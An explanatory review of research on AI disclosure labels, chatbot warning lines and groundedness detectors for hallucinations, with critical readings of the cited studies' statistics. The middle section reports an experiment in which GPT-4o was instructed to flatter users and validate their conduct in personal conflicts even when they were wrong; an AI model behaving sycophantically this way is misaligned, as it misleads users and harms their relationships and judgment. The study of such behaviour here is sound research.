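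In Long and colleagues' study, people who saw an AI notice had 17% lower *odds* of correctly answering a question about what the posts said. Participants got about 79% of the questions right, so the difference is about three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight. Long and colleagues overstate this result when they write that people who saw the notice "knew 17% less" of the content.

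Every post in the experiment was a real CDC message and, as far as the researchers know, was made without AI. The AI labels were therefore false, and they made people doubt sound health advice. The experiment included no false posts, so it can't show whether labels would reduce belief in bad advice more than they reduced belief in good advice.

### True claims and false ones

A few studies include both true and false content. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines in 2024. According to Prajod and colleagues' summary, the label lowered perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it. Readers assumed that AI had done everything without supervision. The penalty disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. Li and Yang, who also used accurate and inaccurate articles, found no significant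 effect of labels on perceived accuracy. Neither result suggests that labels help people tell true from false.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, went further by separating the truth of a claim from the origin of its picture. In April 2025, 1,354 people each judged 24 simulated social media posts. Six posts fell into each of four groups:

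- true claims with human-made images, such as an attempt to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington
- false claims with human-made images, such as the discovery of an unknown species in Chernobyl
- true claims with AI images, such as Lady Gaga's appearance in the second season of *Wednesday*
- false claims with AI images, such as a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham

One group of participants saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. All participants had to identify false claims, so they had good reason to think about whether the claims were true and not just about how the images were made.

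The labels lowered belief in false claims with AI images, as legislators hope they will. They also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Exactly half the AI images in this set of posts illustrated true claims, so a correct label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and people would have done best to ignore it.

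On a real platform, the label might be some evidence that a claim is false, because false claims may use AI images more often than true ones do. Suppose, hypothetically, that labels lower belief in false claims with labelled AI images by 10 percentage points and raise belief in other false claims by 5. Labels would then reduce belief in false claims overall only if more than a third of those claims came with labelled AI images. The rest would include claims with old photographs and misleading captions, and claims with AI images that the platform failed to label. Even if labels reduced belief in false claims overall, some true claims would lose credibility.

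### Content without a label

Wang and colleagues, among others, worry that if some content carries an AI label, people may trust everything else more than they should. The increased belief in false claims with human-made images is the best evidence for this. In a focus group that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, one participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Someone who uses labels this way won't question a misleading photograph once they see that it has no label.

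Research on fact-checking had already found a similar pattern, the implied truth effect. When some headlines carry a warning that they are false, people find the others more believable, perhaps because they assume someone has checked them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), this happens even after researchers explain which items get warnings. The effect is only indirect evidence about AI labels, which concern how content was made, not whether anyone checked it.

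There is some evidence against the idea that people give human-made content extra credit. In the CDC experiment, a statement that no AI was involved did not make posts significantly more credible than no statement. But each participant saw the same kind of notice on all four posts, so they could not compare labelled and unlabelled content. That contrast seems to matter. In an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, which Mitrevska and colleagues describe, attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing, as people do in social media feeds.

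Platforms leave much AI-made content unlabelled, so a missing label is weak evidence of where an image came from and even weaker evidence that the claim beside it is true. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI markers, and only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in a sample of risky content. If 20% of the images in a feed are AI-made, a third of those are labelled, and no human-made images are, then about 14% of the unlabelled images are AI-made. Unlabelled content would deserve slightly more trust, at least about its origin, if platforms labelled nearly everything made with AI.

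Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for labelling human-made content as well, which would distinguish a human-made image from one that nobody has assessed but wouldn't help with a real photograph in a false story. Another option is to label the harm instead of how the content was made, by warning that a post may mislead. LeeYouk reports that both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts in earlier research, but that warnings about harm were better at discouraging people from sharing them. These warnings require someone to work out which posts are misleading, which is much harder than reading an AI marker in a file.

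### Whether the penalty will last

Most of these experiments measure participants' first impressions of a stranger or an invented news outlet that they read about only once. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their results may not carry over to established relationships. A single disclosure is unlikely to outweigh a colleague's ten-year record. The CDC experiment fits this view, since disclosure up front barely affected trust in an agency that participants already knew. It also found no difference in how often people clicked a link for more information, one of the few measures of behaviour in any of these studies.

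Norms may also change. If the penalty arises because AI use seems unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes common, even among people who still have moral doubts about it. The smaller penalty among British readers who had first read about AI in journalism is consistent with this. But Schilke and Reimann found no smaller penalty among frequent users, who are unlikely to find AI strange. Perhaps the penalty depends on whether people think AI use is accepted, which could explain this result, since a person can use ChatGPT every day and still believe that a professor shouldn't.

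The trust penalty for disclosing AI use has been fairly durable so far. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites experiments from 2022 that found lower belief in AI-written news, and researchers still found penalties in 2024 and 2025, after hundreds of millions of people had tried chatbots. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. Repeating the same experiment every year would show whether it does. Including work of varying quality would show whether people were getting better at judging AI-assisted work or just getting used to it.

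## Warnings shown inside a chatbot

Most people who open a chatbot already know that it is an AI, so they learn little from a notice of that fact. They could learn something new from a warning about how the chatbot tends to go wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested both kinds of notice against sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The more specific warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less but didn't clearly reduce its influence on them.

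### The sycophancy experiment

In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. They sent eight messages to a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

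- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label said that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy warning and added that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. In earlier research, sycophantic AI had made people less willing to repair a conflict, so a label that worked should have made them more willing.

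The basic label made no detectable difference to any of these answers. The table gives the effects of the other two labels compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
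| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. If one person who saw no label and one who saw the sycophancy label were picked at random, the first would have more trust in the chatbot's morals only about 55% of the time.

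None of the labels changed how understood, validated or cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this may be why the advice kept its influence, since a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot while flattery may work through their feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

### How wide the gap is between trust and influence

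The results fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, but the paper's title claims more than its data support. The labels' estimated effect on people's belief that they were in the right (−0.08 and −0.09) is nearly as large as the effect on trust in performance (−0.11). Only one of these effects was statistically significant, which is weak evidence that they differ.

The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. For participants' belief that they were right, the confidence intervals for both stronger labels extend past 0.15, so these labels may have had a small but useful effect. There is better evidence that the impact label had no useful effect on repair intentions, because the estimate is close to zero and the interval excludes an improvement of 0.15. The researchers did not check whether participants followed through and apologised.

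The experiment can't show whether a warning helps people reject factual errors. The researchers didn't know who was in the right in each conflict, so they couldn't compare how often people accepted good and bad advice. The warning also applied to every conversation, whereas a warning about factual mistakes appears mostly beside correct answers. Factual warnings might do more good, however, if they prompt people to check, because a user can look up a drug dose but not whether she owes her sister an apology. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the question of hallucination warnings but didn't test any.

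### The standing lines in products

ChatGPT's familiar general warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

Google's notices under AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, have varied more. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reported that Google was testing a much larger notice than the small "Check important info" line seen that April. The larger notice included the instruction "Double-check important information" and a suggestion to look in several places. It still appeared at the bottom of the summary.

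A Guardian investigation in February 2026 found no disclaimer on the summary that users first saw when they searched for health information in Google's AI Overviews. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, which republished the investigation, users had to click "Show more" and read to the end. Google advised them there, in a smaller and lighter font, to consult a professional and warned that "AI responses may include mistakes". Google replied that the summaries frequently include advice to seek medical attention when appropriate. That advice is useful, but it isn't a warning that the summary may be wrong.

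Common Sense Media's mid-2026 product assessment, *Google Search*, notes that Google reminds teenagers more often than older users that AI answers can contain mistakes.

Warnings inside chatbot answers have become rarer. EMARKETER describes a study of medical questions in which 26% of AI outputs from 2022 included a disclaimer that the AI was not qualified to give medical guidance, compared with 1% of outputs from 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer. If later models follow the same pattern, the chatbot's standing warning line is often the only warning a patient gets.

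### Whether the lines change what people accept

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's warning on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three invented patients, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

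The word "fail" in the title is too strong for this result. The confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the rate. The students also followed so little of the advice that a warning could not have lowered their reliance much further. And because the researchers made every case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, rejecting the advice was not clearly better than following it.

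Two earlier experiments, which did separate right answers from wrong ones, produced results more favourable to warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each person saw six genuine answers, six with subtle fabrications and six with blatant ones. One blatant fabrication gave "a brilliant shade of neon green" where the right answer was "white". Half the participants saw a warning beside every answer, stating that it might contain inaccurate information.

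The warning left ratings of genuine answers almost unchanged, at 4.0 out of 5. It lowered ratings of subtle fabrications from 3.3 to 3.1 and of blatant ones from 2.6 to 2.3. Although the same warning appeared on every answer, it helped people tell genuine answers from fabricated ones, presumably by making them think harder about each one. It didn't make them less likely to "like" or share the false answers, and even with the warning they recognised only 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate.

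Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured changes in people's answers instead of ratings. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "accepted" means that people moved their estimate more than halfway towards the advice, and "good" advice was closer to the truth than their first estimate.

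| Task and notice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no reminder | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Logic, reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars, no reminder | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars, reminder | 74% | 53% | 21 points |

On the logic questions, the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad, as a trust signal should. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on several measures, so one such result could easily be due to chance. On the jars, the reminder mostly reduced reliance on good and bad advice alike, and the small improvement in telling the two apart was not significant.

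Both experiments tested the warning under favourable conditions. Two-thirds of the answers in the first and about half the advice in the second were wrong, so suspicion was justified far more often than it would be with a current chatbot. Nahar and colleagues also asked people to judge the accuracy of every answer. But as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, someone using a chatbot at work is usually trying to finish a task. In their review of research on AI advice, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures covered.

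Making people acknowledge a warning may not help either. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 669 people were given a paragraph to edit that an AI had written to express their political views. Some first had to dismiss a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, and saw it again before choosing between the AI's paragraph and their own. Without a warning, people edited the AI's text 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 58% of the time. No version of the warning reliably changed either figure. The warnings were about distorted opinions, not false facts, and although people could hardly have overlooked them, they may not have read them.

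### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated, as when people gradually stop noticing a warning they see often. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), work by Anderson, Vance and colleagues on this effect in computer security warnings. Bo and colleagues raise the related problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep turning out to be unfounded.

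People who have stopped noticing a disclaimer might notice it again if it were larger or in a new place, but larger type won't help those who ignore it because most of the answers beside it are right. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are high, which requires a way to estimate those rates.

It is still unknown how quickly people get used to chatbot notices. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study saw the warning 18 times in about a quarter of an hour, while a regular user sees such a line for years. Experiments this short probably overstate the effect a new notice would have after months of use. They may also understate the effect existing notices have already had, because many participants in the groups without a warning had presumably seen ChatGPT's line many times before. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more reminder, not the difference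 between seeing warnings and never having seen one. A company could learn more by removing the line for a random group of new users and counting how often they open the sources.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims to find signs of "banner blindness" towards AI disclaimers, but the evidence is very weak. Todkar asked 52 participants how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Those who had just read a text with no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5, barely below the 3.2 to 3.4 given by those who had seen one.

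A simpler explanation for the small effects is that people already know what the line tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that makes public service campaigns. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes. But people tend to overstate such habits, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which won't catch a fluent, plausible error.

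Respondents disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes but liked being told to double-check. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and give practical advice on checking, although they think new users may need more reminders. Liking a notice doesn't show that it works, and Google has an obvious interest in notices that don't put people off. Still, the advice fits the reasons people gave for checking. Many checked because the subject was important or their job depended on it, not only because they distrusted the AI. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) also questions the assumption that people check less as they trust more, and notes that none of the research it reviews tested this in everyday chatbot use. If the assumption is wrong, a notice that lowers trust may not make people check more.

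### Honesty and liability

A company might defend the warning as honesty about the product or as legal protection, regardless of how users respond to it. The legal protection is uncertain. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The ruling suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers. But the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a clear warning beside the answer would have protected it.

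Honesty is a better reason to show a warning. People are entitled to know that a product makes mistakes, just as they are entitled to know that they are talking to a machine, and new users may not know that it does. A warning that changes nobody's behaviour also does little harm, unless the company or a regulator treats it as a safeguard and neglects better ones. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of this "false sense of protection".

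An honest notice would inform users better than most of these do. A disclaimer that appears only after clicking "Show more" doesn't reach the many readers who stop at the summary. The wording is also uninformative, since "can make mistakes" is equally true of a chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong and one that gets every third answer wrong. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked to be told how often the AI is wrong and on which subjects it is more reliable. That information may also change behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

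## Checking answers against source documents: Microsoft's groundedness detection and vLLM's HaluGate

A groundedness check compares an AI's answer with the documents the model was supposed to base it on. Companies can pay for a service such as Microsoft's groundedness detection or run an open-source tool such as HaluGate. The better detectors catch most unsupported claims in tests, but they also flag many supported ones. Readers often never learn that the answer was checked.

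### How a check works

In this invented example, a company's chatbot uses the staff handbook to answer questions. An employee asks how much leave she gets and whether she can carry any over.

1. The software searches the handbook and retrieves two passages. One gives staff 20 days of leave a year, and the other lets them carry over up to five.
2. The model reads the passages and writes, "Happy to help! You get 20 days of leave a year. You can carry over up to ten."
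3. The checker splits the answer into claims and discards the greeting.
4. It tests each remaining claim against the passages, which support the 20 days and contradict the ten.
5. It combines the results into a score for the whole answer. One claim of two has support, so the score is 0.5.
6. It compares the score with a threshold, say 0.8.
7. Because the score is too low, the software blocks the answer, rewrites it, shows it with a flag, or shows it unchanged and logs the problem for the developers.

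The third step prevents some false alarms. A checker that tested "Happy to help!" would flag it because no source document supports it. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues found in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild* (2024) that existing detectors made no allowance for small talk and questions. Using customer service conversations from four large brands, they trained small models that outperformed the existing methods. A little data from the companies' own field helped.

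*ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial checker from Deepchecks that follows similar steps. A small classifier removes titles and greetings. The model that tests the claims can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the checker looks up the most relevant passages separately for each claim.

The fifth step involves choosing how to judge the report as a whole, a choice users never see. Suppose a report makes ten claims and one is invented. A strict rule would flag the whole report for that one claim. If the checker instead scores the report by the share of claims that are supported, it gets 0.9 and passes.

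Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a weighted version of that share for AI agents that investigate computer faults:

score = (G + K) / (G + K + U + ρX)

G, U and X are the total weights of the supported, unsupported and contradicted claims, respectively. K covers claims that offer a different but compatible explanation. A claim based on a tool's output weighs more than one the model inferred. If the score is 0.80 or above, the system sends the report. Between 0.65 and 0.80 it rewrites the summary, and below 0.65 it redoes part of the investigation, which uses far more resources.

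The penalty ρ lies between 0 and 1, so a contradicted claim can never lower the score more than an unsupported claim of the same weight. This seems backwards, since a conflict with the source is usually better evidence of an error than a lack of support.

Amazon's contextual grounding check scores each answer for grounding in the source and relevance to the question, and blocks answers that score below the thresholds the developer sets.

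### Two ways to test a claim

One way to check an answer against its source is natural language inference, in which a model labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction, or neutral (neither). For example, the premise "Staff may carry over up to five days" contradicts "You can carry over up to ten" and is neutral towards "You can buy extra leave". A groundedness check uses the source passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and usually flags any claim the passage doesn't entail.

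The models that do this are mostly encoders, which sort text into categories but don't write any. They are small and fast. But most inference datasets pair one or two sentences with one or two others, so training only on those datasets does little to prepare a model for long documents.

The other way is to give a large language model the documents and the answer, and ask it which sentences lack support. The model needs no special training and can explain its verdicts, but it is slower and costs more.

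*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares both approaches at Microsoft, using 1,400 summaries that people had checked. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who tested labels on news articles.) The simplest method looks for names, dates and other entities that appear in the summary but not in the source. The span detector is a small model that marks the words it finds unsupported.

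| Method | Precision | Recall | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity matching | 50% | 40% | not given |
| Inference model | 54% | 59% | 1.2 seconds |
| Span detector | 61% | 67% | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-4 as judge | 60% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |

The span detector performed as well as GPT-4 and took about a sixth of the time, though it was trained on examples that GPT-4 had labelled. Neither was very good, since each missed a third of the faulty summaries and about four in ten of its flags were false.

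Small models also did fairly well on a slightly different task, deciding whether a document contains enough information to answer a question, which a system can do before it writes anything. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), mostly at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, tested this in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*. On one set of questions, a small encoder called RoBERTa-large was right 90.2% of the time and GPT-4o 95.5%. The figures were 88.5% and 98.1% on questions about news articles, and 75.7% and 76.1% on questions about COVID research.

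"Rival" overstates the first two results, since the encoder made twice as many mistakes as GPT-4o on the first set and six times as many on the news set. Abbes and colleagues report a saving in computation of up to 1,000 times, but their figures for individual models show an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using only about 15 times as much as RoBERTa-large. They give no figure for GPT-4o, which is presumably much larger.

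### Tests on RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of AI answers in which people have marked the unsupported words. Six models from 2023 each completed 2,965 tasks, which involved answering everyday questions from web passages, describing businesses from structured data and customer reviews, and summarising news. Two annotators examined each of the 17,790 responses, with a third review where they differed considerably. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were unsupported.

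Some of the errors are easy to miss. One passage recommended a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures.

Gerner and colleagues compiled these results for whole responses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 |
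|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | No | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Yes | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| LettuceDetect (large) | Yes | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| RAG-HAT | Yes | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| Deepchecks' Grounded in Context | No | 79.4% | 87.1% | 83.1% |

The judge caught nearly every faulty response, but more than half of its flags were false positives. Deepchecks tested its own product, and the result depends on a private inference model. The basic method reached an F1 of 72% with publicly available parts.

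Finding the exact words that are unsupported is much harder than judging a whole answer. When Niu and colleagues scored detectors on the characters the detectors marked, GPT-4-turbo's precision fell to 18% and the fine-tuned Llama's to 56%. A highlight on the wrong phrase could lead a reader to check something that was correct, so a good score for whole answers doesn't show that a detector is ready to highlight text.

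Models have improved much since 2023, but researchers still rely on RAGTruth. According to *CORTEX* (2026), it is the only public benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation with human labels detailed enough to test detectors token by token. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that RAGTruth's hallucination labels may correlate with incidental features of the data. For example, 66% of Mistral 7B's responses contained a hallucination, compared with only 14% of GPT-4's, so a detector could score well partly by recognising Mistral's style.

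In a second test, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, with a version of Mistral 7B that they had fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. Most of the researchers work at Amazon, but they didn't test Amazon's own grounding check. On RAGTruth's questions, Claude had 86% recall and 48% precision, while Mistral had 70% recall and 64% precision. On TRIVIA+, a new benchmark with longer documents, Claude was slightly ahead on both measures.

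Every detector tested did worse on long documents. The judge's F1 fell from 71% on documents under 1,000 characters to 62% on those over 5,000, and Mistral's fell from 73% to 50%. Five thousand characters is about two pages, so many workplace documents would be in the longer group.

Artificial errors, on the other hand, are far too easy to detect. A fine-tuned Mistral model reached an F1 of 99.6% on a benchmark where GPT-3.5 had been told to write wrong answers, but only 67% on RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally. Anyone choosing a detector should check whether it was tested on artificial or natural errors.

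### Microsoft's service

Microsoft sells groundedness detection as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a set of tools for developers. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that some applications used to ask a language model whether an answer was grounded, but this missed too many ungrounded claims. It therefore built a custom language model and fine-tuned it for natural language inference. Microsoft's account differs from the results on RAGTruth, where GPT-4-turbo missed very little but raised too many false alarms. However, a model's recall as a judge depends heavily on its instructions.

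According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the developer's program sends the service the AI's text and the source documents, and labels the task as a summary or an answer to a question. For an answer, it also sends the question. The developer chooses the medical or generic domain, which adjusts the detector to the field's vocabulary.

Microsoft's groundedness detection has two modes. The fast mode returns only a verdict, grounded or ungrounded, and suits live applications. The reasoning mode gives a reason for each flagged segment, and Microsoft recommends it for development and debugging. Readers would probably find these reasons more useful than a bare verdict, but under Microsoft's advice mainly developers see them.

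An optional correction feature, which the documentation still lists as a preview, rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, the source names a patient as Jane, the summary calls her Kevin, and the service changes Kevin to Jane. In another, the AI gives the interest rate as 5%, the source gives 4.5% "As of July 2024", and the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This correction drops the date, the one detail that would let a customer see that the figure might be old. If the rate had since risen to 5%, the service would have made a correct answer wrong.

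Each request to Microsoft's groundedness detection can include up to 55,000 characters of source documents and 7,500 characters of text to check. Microsoft supports only English, but the method can work in other languages. In *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications*, Verdha (2025) of TU Wien machine-translated RAGTruth into German and trained a detector on the translation. The detector reached an F1 of 75%, better than a small GPT-4 model acting as judge.

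Microsoft's groundedness detection entered public preview in March 2024, according to *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, and the documentation still labelled it a preview in December 2025. Microsoft still offered detection and correction on its product page in August 2026. The guide to the service gives no precision or recall figures, so customers have to measure them on their own documents.

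### A detector in production

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft give a rare description of such a detector in daily use, though they don't name the products that rely on it. Their system runs entity matching, the inference model and the span detector on each output, then combines the results into one score using a model made of many small decision trees. The team used several detectors because hallucinations take many forms. In a sample they examined by hand, only 5% of the contradictions with the source came from new names or other entities, which simple matching could have caught.

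The first version blocked every output above the threshold, which was 3.2% of outputs over a month. The later version sends those outputs to GPT-4 for rewriting, and the share of outputs blocked fell to 0.58%. The check takes 1.2 seconds for a typical request, and rewriting adds several seconds for the few outputs that need it.

Rewriting often fails to correct the errors. In a test, GPT-4 fixed 66% of them when given thorough instructions, but it wrote 587 tokens on average. With shorter instructions to rewrite only the faulty sentences, it fixed 45% and wrote 130 tokens. For production, the team accepted fewer fixes in exchange for speed.

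They also had a person check the system on 630 bullet points from summaries. It flagged 25, and 15 of those flags were correct, a precision of 60%. Rewriting fixed 10 of the 15. With so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be between about 40% and 77%.

On live traffic, precision was above 80% when GPT-4 judged which flags were right. But GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so this figure partly measures how well the detectors reproduce GPT-4's judgments. The human reviewer's figure of 60% is also uncertain. In an earlier comparison, Wang and colleagues examined 20 outputs on which human annotators and GPT-4 disagreed, and found that the annotators were wrong about 11. In ten of those cases, they had missed a real error. If the person who checked the 25 flags made similar mistakes, the true precision is higher than 60%.

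The reported production results don't include recall, because the person checked only the flagged points. If 5% of the 630 bullet points contained errors, the system caught 15 out of about 32, or less than half. The team set it up to favour precision, since a product that keeps blocking its own answers is hard to use.

### HaluGate

HaluGate is part of vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that directs requests to different language models. *Token-Level Truth*, a vLLM blog post from December 2025, gives the example of a user asking when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a tool, which returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but then tells the user that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate treats the tool's output as the source document and checks the answer against it.

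HaluGate's first filter classifies each request by whether the answer needs checking. Questions of fact, such as the date of Einstein's birthday, are checked, and requests for poems, opinions or help with code skip the check. The filter takes about 12 milliseconds and was right 96.4% of the time on validation data. It saves work and avoids flagging a poem for unsupported claims. vLLM reports a 72.2% efficiency gain where about 35% of requests are non-factual. This figure is hard to explain, because skipping 35% of the checks should save only about 35% of the work, unless the skipped requests are much longer than the others.

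For the remaining requests, a small encoder processes the source, question and answer together and estimates how likely each token of the answer is to be unsupported by the source. HaluGate flags tokens above a confidence threshold, 0.8 by default, and merges neighbouring ones into spans. In the example, the flagged spans are "1950" and "500 meters".

An inference model then compares each span with the source. HaluGate gives the span a severity of 4 if the source contradicts it and 2 if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If the source supports the span, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. vLLM also tried using one model to both find and classify errors, but its F1 score was only 21.7%.

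The token detector by itself has an F1 of 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole pipeline. The inference step can improve precision by removing false flags, but it can't recover errors the detector missed. At the same threshold, the pipeline must therefore also miss nearly half of all hallucinations, or more if the inference step removes some correct flags.

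HaluGate's main advantage is speed. The whole check takes 76 milliseconds for a typical request and 162 for the slowest 1%, without a GPU. vLLM says using GPT-4 as a judge takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents per request. GPT-4 is an old model, and vLLM is promoting its own tool, but the difference is large. vLLM also reports that detection takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 with 16,000, so the figures for the whole check must describe fairly short sources. Even 365 milliseconds adds little to the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM says it takes to write a typical answer.

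The operator decides what happens when HaluGate flags an answer. HaluGate can block the answer, insert a warning into its text, or just log the result. It can also attach the result as a header, a line of data sent with the answer that the application can read but the user doesn't normally see.

HaluGate marks the answer to a factual question as unverified when there is no tool output to check it against. This is more honest than letting the answer pass as if it had been checked. But in an application that rarely uses tools, the mark would appear on nearly every factual answer, and users would learn little more from it than from a general warning.

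### When most answers are right

In RAGTruth, 43% of the responses contained a hallucination. A good product today makes far fewer errors, so a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 30 of which contain errors, and the detector has 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 24 of the 30 errors and about 48 of the 970 sound answers. Only about a third of its flags are correct, and it misses six errors.

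These flags are still useful to someone willing to check. A flagged answer is wrong 33% of the time and an unflagged one about 0.6%, compared with 3% for answers overall. A user could find most of the errors in 1,000 answers by checking the 72 that are flagged. Blocking flagged answers is harder to justify, because the product would lose two correct answers for every error it stopped.

Real detectors can do worse than this invented one. Chen and colleagues don't report false alarm rates for RAGTruth's questions, but the precision, recall and accuracy they report imply rates of about 20% for the judge and 9% for fine-tuned Mistral. The results below apply those rates to the same 1,000 answers.

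| Detector | Errors flagged (of 30) | Sound answers flagged (of 970) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 24 | 48 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 26 | about 200 | 11% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 21 | about 84 | 20% |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they assume the detectors would perform equally well on a better chatbot's answers. A better chatbot's remaining errors may be subtler, and Niu and colleagues found subtle errors harder to detect. On the other hand, judges newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet should do better. A developer can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, as Microsoft's production team did, but the detector will then miss more errors.

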